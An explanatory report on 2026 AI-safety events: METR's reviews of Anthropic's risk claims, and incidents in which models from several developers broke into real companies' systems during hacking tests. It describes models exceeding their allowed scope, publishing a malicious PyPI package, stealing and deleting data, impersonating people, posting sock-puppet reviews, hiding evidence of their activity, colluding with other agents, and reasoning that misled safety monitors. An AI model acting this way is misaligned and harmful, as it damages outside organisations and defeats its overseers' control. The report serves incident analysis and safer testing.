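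Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misalignment into eight claims, the first being that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. METR's harshest review covered this argument. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk as of July was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

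Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and described their review as relatively lightweight. Reviewers who have only a report can spot a gap in its argument but can't gather the evidence to fill it. If Anthropic's tests miss some kind of misbehaviour, a report based on those tests will probably miss it too, and METR would have to run its own tests to find out.

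Reassurance based on limited capabilities may not last long either. In October 2025, Anthropic could still cite Opus 4's unreliability on tasks longer than tens of minutes. Thirteen months later, public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours.

### How much is AI speeding up Anthropic's research?

If models help to build their successors, capabilities could rise faster than companies can test for new dangers. In August 2026, METR began studying whether this was happening at Anthropic. It published the study in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

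Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and AI use. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that they did not test the unreleased models and had not asked to.

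Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A true multiple near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the reasoning.

The main public evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI built by combining many benchmarks. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

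The interval understates the uncertainty, because it covers only the error in each model's score. When METR varied its assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Adding models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because it tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. An unusually slow period before October 2025 would also exaggerate the later increase.

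Access to scores for unreleased models helped test whether progress had stayed faster or had only jumped once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models' scores alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by a return to the old pace. The internal models' scores make that explanation much less likely because they show the faster progress continuing.

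METR was less sure how much of the change AI had caused. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thought other factors had probably mattered a lot in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. Employees also answered quick polls on Slack by clicking an emoji, and their average estimate was that Anthropic's best internal model sped up their own work about 12 times. METR treated this result as very loose evidence.

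A twelvefold gain for individuals can be consistent with only a doubling of overall progress. Cotra (2026), who did not work on the study, gives a rough calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from more training compute and better methods. If the two had contributed equally and compute kept growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double.

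Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter about equally, so the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, and tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten because new ideas get harder to find. That is close to the staff's figure, but the agreement doesn't prove much because the model's weights are assumed and the staff's figure comes from an emoji poll.

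METR used the same access to review Anthropic's public claim from August that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Doubling matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much, if the increase is plausibly due to AI. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

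METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. A reviewer with only the public report could have questioned Anthropic's wording, but would not have known how close the company's own estimate was to two.

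METR's separate estimate of the speed-up doesn't settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy compares it with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If Anthropic had once progressed faster than it did in METR's comparison period, the speed-up would be smaller by the policy's measure. Cotra nevertheless concluded from the study and the policy that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

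## What went wrong in Irregular's test environment?

METR reported in May 2026 that agents routinely overstepped their limits on hard tasks. Claude models had already done so in January and April, when they broke into outside organisations' real systems from Irregular's test environment without Anthropic or Irregular knowing.

The models had internet access, although their instructions ruled it out. Some models failed to reach their practice target and looked for it elsewhere. They found real systems and attacked them as though those systems were part of the exercise. By the end of July 2026, this had happened with models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google.

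### The four Claude incidents

Anthropic counts four incidents across seven runs. In each run, a single copy of a model worked alone for about 10 to 34 hours. No model had to break out of the environment, because the connection was already open. In the three incidents Anthropic has described in detail, the models got in through basic weaknesses, such as poor passwords.

The earliest incident, in January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's assessment of September 2026, the model broke into third parties' systems after finding that it could not abort its task. Anthropic discovered this case last and has studied it least. The company did not describe the damage in its summary or say whether the victims had noticed, though it has since told them. It tentatively judged the case to be no more severe than the other three.

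The most damaging incident happened in the malicious employee scenario. Irregular had given the fictional company a name that matched the web domain of a real one. Irregular says the real domain was not widely known and that its initial check missed the connection. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one online, and broke in. It took credentials for the company's applications and infrastructure, and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data.

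That was the damage Anthropic reported on 30 July. In September, it added that Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The deletion makes the harm much worse, because a company can replace stolen passwords but can recover deleted records only if it kept a copy.

Claude Mythos 5 caused damage through PyPI, the public registry where most Python programmers get packages. A document inside the exercise told a fictional company's new developers to install a package that did not exist. Mythos 5 wrote a malicious package with that name and set out to publish it so that the fictional company's computers would install it. It needed an email address to register on PyPI, and it tried several ways of paying for a phone number to set up an email account before it found a free email service that worked.

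The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded it and ran its hidden malicious code. One was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. The code sent the company's credentials to a collection point that the model had set up, and the model used them to get into the company's database. The model had not picked this company as a target and had no prior information about it. Anthropic describes stolen credentials from only one of the 15 systems.

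PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically, but Anthropic learned of the attack only when it searched its own transcripts in July. No other outside party's defences are known to have reacted at the time.

The remaining incident involved an internal research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5. When it could not reach its fictional target, it scanned about 9,000 others on the internet and broke into one company's public-facing application. It stopped later in the run, when it determined that the machine it had entered was in a cloud account unrelated to the exercise. Anthropic's July account describes unauthorised access but no stolen or deleted data. Its September summary refers to "third-party accounts" in the plural, so the model may have gone beyond that application.

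When Anthropic published its July account, it had reached two of the three organisations in these later incidents and was still trying to contact the third. Neither of the two had noticed the intrusion. A spokesperson declined to name the companies (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), so it is hard for others to check the extent of the damage.

### How the incidents came to light

Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. It found suspicious transcripts that day and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day, it had identified three incidents.

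Word then passed through Irregular to the other developers. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, quotes an Irregular spokesperson as saying that the company had notified all the relevant labs in late July. The public found out much more gradually:

| Developer | When the model broke in | When the developer learned of it | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
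| Anthropic, three incidents | April onwards | 24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI | not stated | 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | early July | late July, by Irregular's account | 5 August |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | September |
| Google | May | late July | 18 September |

Irregular's environment had an open connection in at least some tests from January to July. No one discovered the January break-in for about seven months.

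After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to roughly 481 million, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An automated scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This is reasonably good evidence that Anthropic has found its serious cases, but there may be milder ones it missed, and the search covered only Claude's transcripts.

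### OpenAI, Meta and Google

OpenAI reports an incident similar to the shared-name case Anthropic described. The instructions to OpenAI's model also ruled out internet access, and the fictional target's name also matched a real domain. The model exploited a basic weakness in the real website, then found credentials and used them to operate the site.

By 4 August, Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's own data, but its audit was not finished. OpenAI reported that the affected parties had been notified but did not say whether they had already noticed the incident.

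OpenAI did not name the model. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* lists GPT-5.6 Sol among the models involved, but OpenAI's post mentions that model only when discussing the separate UK AISI test. CyberScoop also attributes the shared-name break-in to Mythos, but Anthropic says it was Opus 4.7.

Meta acknowledged its incident on 5 August, after the news site The Information reported it. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), a spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for giving one of Meta's models internet access. The model then exploited a security vulnerability at another company. Meta did not name the model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026), but The Information had identified it as Muse Spark 1.1.

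Two days later, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) wrote to Meta asking for details missing from the statement. The office asked what the misconfiguration was, what isolation standards Meta had for such tests, and whether Meta had followed them. It also requested a timeline of when Meta first detected the activity and when it told the affected organisations.

Meta has since given a fuller account, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). The break-in happened in early July, before Muse Spark 1.1 was released. The model accessed information and changed a website's database, and Meta's security team reviewed more than 10,000 records of the model's actions. EconoTimes does not report whether the website's owner had noticed the break-in.

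Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, dated 9 July 2026, concludes that the model was safe enough to release. If Meta first heard about the break-in from Irregular in late July, it released the model without knowing that a test version had just attacked another company.

In May, one of Google's Gemini models entered the systems of three companies during an Irregular capture-the-flag exercise. The fictional company in the exercise again had the same name as a real one. Sabin reports that the model guessed passwords to get into one system and used credentials from a public repository to get into the other two. It stopped when it identified the companies as real.

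*Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Gemini retrieved no information from the affected organisations. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said her team had contacted them. Sabin does not report whether any of them had already noticed the intrusions.

Google did not think the break-ins required public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It confirmed them about seven weeks after learning of them from Irregular, and only after The Wall Street Journal had reported them.

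Adding up the developers' figures would probably overstate the number of victims. Irregular wrote that different models had attacked the same real domain and that the shared-name incident involved "a few" of its customers, so Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's model probably broke into the same organisation. Meta's and Google's models may have too. In that case, the owner of one little-known website would have to work out which of several models had copied, changed or deleted its data.

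### Irregular's explanation

In its August account, Irregular wrote that internet access had been "unintentionally made available" and attributed the shared name to "human oversight", by which it meant that people had overlooked something. Irregular also pointed out that the real site lacked several common protections, so most frontier models could easily have broken into it.

Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Anthropic's first search found six in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, but that total covers all the cyber evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, not only those in Irregular's environment. Neither figure gives the rate in the scenarios that went wrong. Four of the six runs came from the same evaluation, so the rate there may have been much higher.

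Irregular also wrote that it had no evidence of a breach of its customers' systems or a leak of their data. Its customers are the AI developers, so this statement doesn't cover the organisations that the models attacked.

Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, gave a more specific explanation on 3 November at Bloomberg Tech, a conference in London. According to EconoTimes, relaying Bloomberg's report, he said the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests, mentioned time pressure, and said Irregular had corrected the problem the same day.

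This suggests that Irregular had a way to seal the environment and failed to use it. The time pressure is plausible, given how quickly Irregular completes its evaluations. But one rushed job wouldn't explain break-ins spread over half a year. Either Irregular repeated the mistake, or it made it once and kept reusing the faulty setup. The speed of the repair is also weak evidence of how long the exposure lasted, since Irregular could fix the problem only once it knew about it.

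### Where the accounts differ

In the summary at the top of its August post, Irregular wrote that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but further down it wrote that the timing had allowed "some of the relevant parties" to finish their disclosures. The second statement is accurate, because Google had not commented publicly, although Irregular had notified the relevant labs in late July. Anyone who relied on the summary would have thought in August that the list of affected developers was complete.

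Irregular and Anthropic also differ on how many scenarios were involved. Irregular wrote that the issue "originated from a single evaluation scenario", while Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. The two statements are compatible if Irregular was referring only to the shared-name case. Most of Irregular's post supports that reading, since Irregular says it will focus mainly on that incident and describes only the malicious employee scenario in detail.

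However, the summary claims more broadly that all the later disclosures concerned the same issue that a customer, evidently Anthropic, had disclosed on 30 July. That disclosure included the PyPI package and the scan of 9,000 targets. An open connection in the malicious employee scenario could not have let a model in a different scenario publish software on PyPI.

Alternatively, several scenarios may have shared one faulty setup. Irregular wrote that the problems arose in one of its most sophisticated "evaluation sets", and a set can contain many scenarios. According to The News' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration*, a spokesperson described Meta's incident as the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. A shared fault would fit Anthropic's account well, but "single evaluation scenario" would then be inaccurate.

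Irregular wrote that it had disabled "the affected evaluation", which would have been enough only if just one evaluation was affected. Its spokesperson told Axios in September that it had since fixed all known issues on its side.

Even on the narrow reading, Irregular's account of the shared-name case doesn't fully match Google's. Irregular described attacks on the real domain and one instance in which a model moved on to a site with a similar name, where it found publicly posted credentials. That makes two outside targets, but Gemini entered the systems of three companies.

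In one passage, Anthropic's July account attributes the open connection to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", and in another to a misconfiguration that neither side knew about. The first explanation suggests that the two companies had different ideas about whether the environment should be online, while the second suggests that both wanted it offline and somebody set it up wrongly.

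Most of the later statements point to misconfiguration. OpenAI and Meta both used the word, and OpenAI added that the tests were meant to be isolated. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, attributes the access to a misconfiguration inside the partner's environment.

There is also some evidence of a misunderstanding. A source familiar with the matter told Axios that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards. According to Sabin, this left unclear how each side expected the "typically internet-enabled evaluations" to run. Irregular also plans to document each challenge's setup with its customers "to prevent future misunderstandings".

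Both explanations could be true. Perhaps Irregular's evaluations normally had internet access, the developers assumed theirs would not, and nobody made sure Irregular's staff turned on the isolation controls. Lahav's remarks fit this version, but neither company has confirmed it. Also, if internet access was typical, some of Irregular's engineers presumably knew the environment could go online. Yet Anthropic says neither side was aware of the open connection, and Irregular told The Wall Street Journal that Gemini's connection was unintended.

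The disagreement about the instructions is easier to resolve. Irregular says it gave the internal addresses where the model should find its target, while Anthropic says its prompt set no limits on where to look. Both can be right, because telling a model where something is doesn't forbid it from searching elsewhere. The two companies may also be describing different texts, since Irregular wrote the scenario and Anthropic supplied its own prompt.

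It remains unclear whether the target could be found at those addresses. Irregular wrote that models went after the real domain "despite receiving no such instructions", which suggests that the exercise was working and the models strayed from it. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.7 turned to the real company after having trouble reaching the simulated one, and the research model began scanning the internet because it could not reach its target at all.

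Anthropic has since added a pre-release test in which a capture-the-flag task is misconfigured and cannot be solved within its scope. It wrote that it had never tested such a task before the incidents. This suggests that at least one of the original tasks may have been impossible to complete as intended. If so, the environment had a second fault, besides the open connection, that Irregular's August post does not mention.

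## Why was the failure missed, and which safeguards have been added since?

Anthropic had transcripts of all four break-ins, but nobody noticed what was in them. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests live. For most of the others, it ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts after the tests finished. If it sampled one run in twenty, the sample would have had only about a 10% chance of including at least one of two break-ins in a batch.

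Reviewing every run would have produced many false alarms. Irregular points out that the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks by design, so ordinary security monitors flag most of what a model is supposed to do. Break-ins were also very rare.

### Two break-ins in 20,000 runs

Suppose that 20,000 runs contain two real incidents. A monitor catches 95% of incidents and wrongly flags 1% of the other runs. It will probably catch both incidents, but it will also raise about 200 false alarms. The chance that any one alarm is real is:

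$$\frac{0.95 \times 2}{0.95 \times 2 + 0.01 \times 19{,}998} \approx 0.9\%$$

Somebody would have to check about a hundred alarms for each real break-in, and a single transcript can contain 2,000 actions.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate would be hard to achieve on runs that long. A monitor that judged each action separately and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 harmless actions would raise a false alarm in about 86% of runs with 2,000 actions. To get that down to 1%, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless action in 200,000. Anthropic later ran the cyber classifiers from its released models on three of the incident transcripts. The classifiers flagged more than 40% of the turns in each, including many from before the model had reached the internet.

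Irregular says another reason the failure was missed is that the break-ins usually came late in a run. That fits the shared-name case, where Opus 4.7 found the real company at about action 1,816 of 2,074 in the run Anthropic studied most closely. But Mythos 5 reached the internet at about action 30. By action 82 it had written that uploading its package to the real PyPI would be a real attack, before deciding that it was probably in a simulation. A reviewer who read only the beginning of that transcript would have had good reason to stop the run.

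Irregular's explanation accounts for the missed break-ins better than for the missed internet connection. Deciding whether an attack is aimed at the right target takes judgement, but checking whether a supposedly sealed environment has contacted the outside world is much easier, because its only connection should be the link to the model. Anthropic accepts that either company could have found the problem sooner by checking every route to the internet beforehand or reviewing the network logs more thoroughly. If Irregular's evaluations were typically online, as Axios reported, outside traffic may have looked routine to its staff.

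Heavy use can hide other kinds of intrusion too. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole one of its keys for public models in March and spent about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. The theft was hard to notice because staff were used to large token counts and spurious error messages from their own evaluations, and because the developer had given METR the credits free, so no bill arrived to alert them. METR separately did an initial scan of its evaluations and, as of 31 August, had no evidence that agents had hacked third parties during them.

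### Searching the old transcripts

To disclose quickly, Anthropic relied on an AI agent for its first search, which covered 141,006 runs. The search missed a set of transcripts from other runs that had also been online, including the transcripts of the January incident. Even a perfect monitor would have missed the incident, because it would not have been given those transcripts.

The second search covered about 481 million transcripts. It avoided much of this problem by including everything from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, as well as subagent logs. The automated first stage passed on about 2% of the transcripts, which was still too many for people to read, so Claude reviewed them.

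The search found all four known incidents again, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Using Claude as the reviewer is another reason for caution, because Anthropic has found that a model's mistaken reasoning can sometimes persuade an AI monitor that an attack is harmless.

### UK AISI's incident

UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August 2026, describes a failure that was found much faster. The Institute began a test on 25 July to compare a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models in 122 runs. On the morning of 28 July, the Institute's security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

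Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert, and within an hour they had ended all the runs and isolated the relevant machines. Detection had taken about three days, compared with about seven months for the January break-in from Irregular's environment. OpenAI says UK AISI told it about the incident on 3 August, six days after the alert. UK AISI also notified GitHub, the code-sharing site where much of the activity took place, before publishing its report.

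The Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, spread over nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, which it had apparently mistaken for part of the exercise. It researched the project's maintainers, invented people to vouch for the code, and emailed the maintainers under false names.

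Willison (2026) reproduces a 34.5-hour timeline of this run from UK AISI's technical report. A suspicious member of the public tested the code in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. Somebody warned publicly that the code was malware. Mythos 5 denied this and used a second account to post a supposedly independent review in its own support. A maintainer rejected the code. UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm but acknowledged that several attempts had failed only narrowly, because people were vigilant.

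The agents also helped one another, sometimes across companies. One posted public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left in public.

The agents had a live connection so that they could download tools, but UK AISI's instructions did not explain what else they could do with it. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the task appear impossible for the agent to solve within its scope. UK AISI thinks this encouraged more extreme methods, though some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions.

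The test machines kept the agents away from UK AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break through. But this barrier did not protect people outside the Institute. Willison was surprised that the network had no restrictions at all, and thought the attacks were "entirely unsurprising" given that the developers' filters were also switched off. UK AISI concedes that it had accepted the risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. A warning had come on 21 July, four days before the test began, when UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

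The Institute had no monitor designed to watch the test as it ran. The false-alarm problem would not have justified this, because with ten bad runs out of 122, the monitor in the earlier calculation would catch nine or ten of them and raise about one false alarm.

### Sealing the network

Anthropic paused external hacking tests of its unreleased models after the July discoveries and had resumed them under new conditions by 31 August. It follows these conditions itself and has asked every organisation testing such models with reduced cyber safeguards to accept them.

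By default, a test now has to run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The only outside connection should be to the model's API, the interface the testing software uses to communicate with the model. The evaluator has to verify this setup before every evaluation.

Isolation would have stopped all the known break-ins from Irregular's environment. But the environment was already supposed to be isolated, so the important change is checking that it is. The check has to cover every machine in the exercise, because Anthropic's internal research model got online through its target machines and Mythos 5 used credentials it found inside the exercise. An engineer who tested only the machine where the model started might have wrongly concluded that the environment was isolated.

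Anthropic asks evaluators to have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. This would probably have exposed the route Mythos 5 found, since the model needed only about 30 actions to get online without anyone asking it to escape. The main drawback is the time this takes. Anthropic wants evaluators to test at length, but Irregular usually has only 48 to 72 hours for a whole evaluation, and one of the runs that went wrong lasted about 34 hours.

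Anthropic, like Irregular, has had misconfigurations in its tests. When it scanned its recent internal tests, it found various misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a compromise of outside systems. It found no model that had broken through a sandbox boundary to reach forbidden outside resources.

Even a correctly configured sandbox may not contain a model if the sandbox software has an unknown flaw. OpenAI's models escaped through such a flaw before the Hugging Face intrusion. Anthropic has moved its high-risk internal hacking tests to stronger isolation and is having unreleased models attack the underlying software to find weaknesses.

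Sealing the network makes some scenarios harder to build. In the PyPI case, Anthropic is unsure whether publishing the missing package was the intended solution, but thinks it plausible. A sealed version would need an imitation of PyPI and a simulated employee who installed packages from it. This is feasible but gives the model more chances to notice that the setting is artificial. A sealed test also can't measure how well a model uses a bug fix published an hour earlier, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in one of Irregular's tests.

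For tests that need the internet, Anthropic says it will work out with the evaluator whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes outside the test's scope. Irregular still considers controlled internet access essential for some tests. It promised a white paper on safer testing practices in August, and OpenAI said it would take part.

UK AISI decided to require staff to justify internet access each time, and began adding to its cyber ranges the detailed network controls it already used in all its other evaluations. On 1 October it published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

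The effect of these controls depends on the details. If UK AISI only limited agents to a list of useful sites, the list would probably include GitHub, which hosts many hacking tools, and an agent could still submit malicious code to somebody's project there. Giving agents a local copy of the tools, or a connection that allowed downloads but blocked posting, would have stopped the attack on the open-source project. The test would have been almost as realistic, since UK AISI had provided internet access so that agents could get tools.

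Irregular has also proposed checking fictional company names again before each run, since people keep registering new domains. This would barely affect the tests' realism and could have prevented the shared-name break-ins, but not the PyPI attack or the scan of 9,000 targets. Even the name check might miss some conflicts if it searches only for exact matches. Anthropic's September account describes the real company's name as "nearly identical" to the fictional one, and Irregular says one model moved on to a site whose name was only somewhat similar.

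### Solvable tasks and clear limits

Both Anthropic and UK AISI now want evaluators to confirm that a task has a solution before they run it. This would have caught the faulty prompts in UK AISI's test. But two of the Claude incidents began with tasks that became impossible partway through. The research model's target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, while the model was still working. In the January incident, Opus 4.6 accidentally gave its target a network address that conflicted with another machine's, which made the target unreachable. To catch these failures, an evaluator would have to keep checking during the run that the target was available.

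A working way to quit might have helped as much. Opus 4.6 recognised that its task was impossible and tried to abort it, but a misconfiguration in Anthropic's own testing software prevented this. It tried to give up seven more times before the session ended. Anthropic later replayed the research model's run and told it that it could stop without penalty if the environment had failed. In every replay, the model quit within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. However, a model with an easy exit may also abandon tasks that are difficult but possible, which would lead the evaluator to underestimate its ability.

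Anthropic's conditions also require every prompt to state the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries. Evaluators should write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a claim that the model has no access may be false. In the Irregular tests, that false claim gave the models a reason to treat real websites as simulated.

Clear limits would probably have helped, but Anthropic's experiments suggest that a model can stop following them as it works. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 near the points where it had taken harmful actions and added a reminder to touch only the systems named in its task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read, but 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. Mythos 5 was already close to doing harm when these restarts began, and the same reminder at the beginning of the run might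 have kept it from getting that far. Still, evaluators shouldn't rely on one sentence in the opening prompt to control a run of 2,000 actions.

Stating the scope also makes a test easier, because the model no longer has to work out which machines matter. Evaluators can limit this effect by naming a whole network as the scope, so that the model still has to find the right machine.

Newer models may not stay within the limits any more reliably. GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target in OpenAI's own test, but UK AISI reported on 28 September that, in its simulations, the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

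### Watching the tests live

Anthropic's partners are now supposed to monitor a model's reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously. The monitor has to be given the scope of the exercise, which should reduce false alarms from permitted attacks. If a model leaves the scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the run. UK AISI said in August that it was also introducing live monitoring. Irregular is expanding manual review and wants better tools for telling permitted attacks from real ones.

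For its internal tests, Anthropic built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in the Irregular incidents. Anthropic designed the monitors after seeing those incidents, so this result is weak evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar failure.

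Anthropic also tried two monitors it had designed for other purposes. The "auto mode" filter in Claude Code, its programming agent, blocks dangerous actions before they happen. The other monitor reviews transcripts afterwards, mainly for sabotage.

| Monitor | Mythos 5, PyPI | Opus 4.7, shared name | Research model, scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, share of actions blocked | 66% | 55% | 7% |
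| Later review, share of actions flagged | about 1% | about 50% during the attack | flagged, but probably only because the model wrote about the harm |
| Later review without the model's reasoning | about 50% | not stated | nothing flagged |

The result for Mythos 5 is the most worrying. Its reasoning stated that the environment was simulated, which led the monitor to classify the attack as permitted. Removing the reasoning from the monitor's input solved the problem in that case but made the monitor useless for the research model, whose actions alone did not reveal the harm. An evaluator could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and act on either alarm, though this would cause more false alarms. Checking directly for outside connections would avoid much of this problem.

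Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring is designed to alert its staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and to pause the model automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Its value depends on what triggers the alert. Mythos 5 took more than 1,300 actions between reaching the internet and publishing its package, so an alert at the first outside connection would probably have come in time. An alert triggered only by the publication could have left the package online for up to half an hour, during which outside systems might have installed it.

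That monitoring applies to OpenAI's own systems. On 4 August, OpenAI announced a review of outside tests that would cover internet access, reduced safeguards, isolation, the handling of passwords and keys, monitoring, and when evaluators should stop a test and notify the developer. These are the right subjects, but the review can be judged only by the rules OpenAI adopts.

Automatic stopping makes false alarms easier to tolerate. If a monitor wrongly stops 200 runs out of 20,000, the evaluator can repeat them, which is usually cheaper than having experts read 200 long transcripts before deciding what to do. But the wrongly stopped runs may include the most inventive attacks, because those look most like an escape. If the evaluator counts the stopped runs as failed attempts, the test will understate what the model can do.

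Evaluators also have to protect the monitoring from the models. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to hide evidence in the Irregular incidents, but in UK AISI's test, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity on GitHub to make it look harmless. In October, METR argued that developers should protect the tools they use to observe AI agents as carefully as other critical security systems, because agents had started covering up evidence of misbehaviour.

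## Who is responsible when a partner's test environment fails?

Anthropic now expects evaluators to verify the sandbox before each test of an unreleased model with reduced safeguards. In the first half of 2026, responsibility for this check was much less clear. Irregular had built the environment, but Anthropic had chosen to run models in it without their usual safeguards.

### Who controlled what

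The accounts that Anthropic and Irregular published cover most of how control was divided in the Claude incidents. The last column of the table partly reflects hindsight.

| Part of the test | Who set it | Who else could have caught the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Anthropic, which told Claude it had no internet access; Irregular supplied the target's name and addresses | Irregular, by comparing Anthropic's claim with its own network |
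| Scenario | Irregular, including the fictional company's name | Anthropic, by looking up the name |
| Network | Irregular | Anthropic, by testing for a route to the internet |
| Safeguards | Anthropic, which left its classifiers and usual misuse monitoring off | Irregular, by refusing to start until someone had checked the isolation |
| Monitoring | Both, since both had logs they could have reviewed more thoroughly | Neither had an outside check |
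| Telling the victims | Anthropic, for the three incidents it disclosed in July | Irregular, which says it made sure the affected parties heard |

The network matters most, and Irregular was in the best position to seal it. But Anthropic had a particular reason to check. It writes that running models without the usual safeguards is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained", so its own decision to run them that way depended on whether another company's network was sealed.

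Lee and Ramsden (2026), writing for the law firm Jones Walker, say that Anthropic ran the environment jointly with Irregular, whereas Anthropic calls it Irregular's environment. If a court accepted the joint description, Anthropic would find it harder to treat the network as someone else's responsibility.

Developers had less control where the evaluator ran the test itself, as Irregular did for OpenAI and UK AISI did in July.

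### What the companies have said

A company can help cause a break-in without owing anybody money for it. Irregular's open network, Anthropic's prompt and the missing classifiers all contributed to the shared-name attack, which probably would not have happened if any one of these had been different. Irregular and Anthropic's contract determines what they owe each other, while the law determines what either owes the organisations attacked or the state. The public may also reasonably expect an explanation that no contract or law requires. Google's silence about its incident, for example, may have been lawful and still fallen short of that expectation.

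Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is a sensible attitude for prevention, because two companies will catch more problems if each checks the network than if each assumes the other has. But the words "as if" limit the concession to the work of preventing a repeat. Anthropic did not say that it was legally at fault or would compensate anyone.

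Irregular attributed the fictional company's name to "human oversight" but did not say the same of the open connection, so it conceded less than it may seem to. Meta and OpenAI both traced the connection to Irregular's environment, but OpenAI also promised to review how it agrees on scope with its evaluators.

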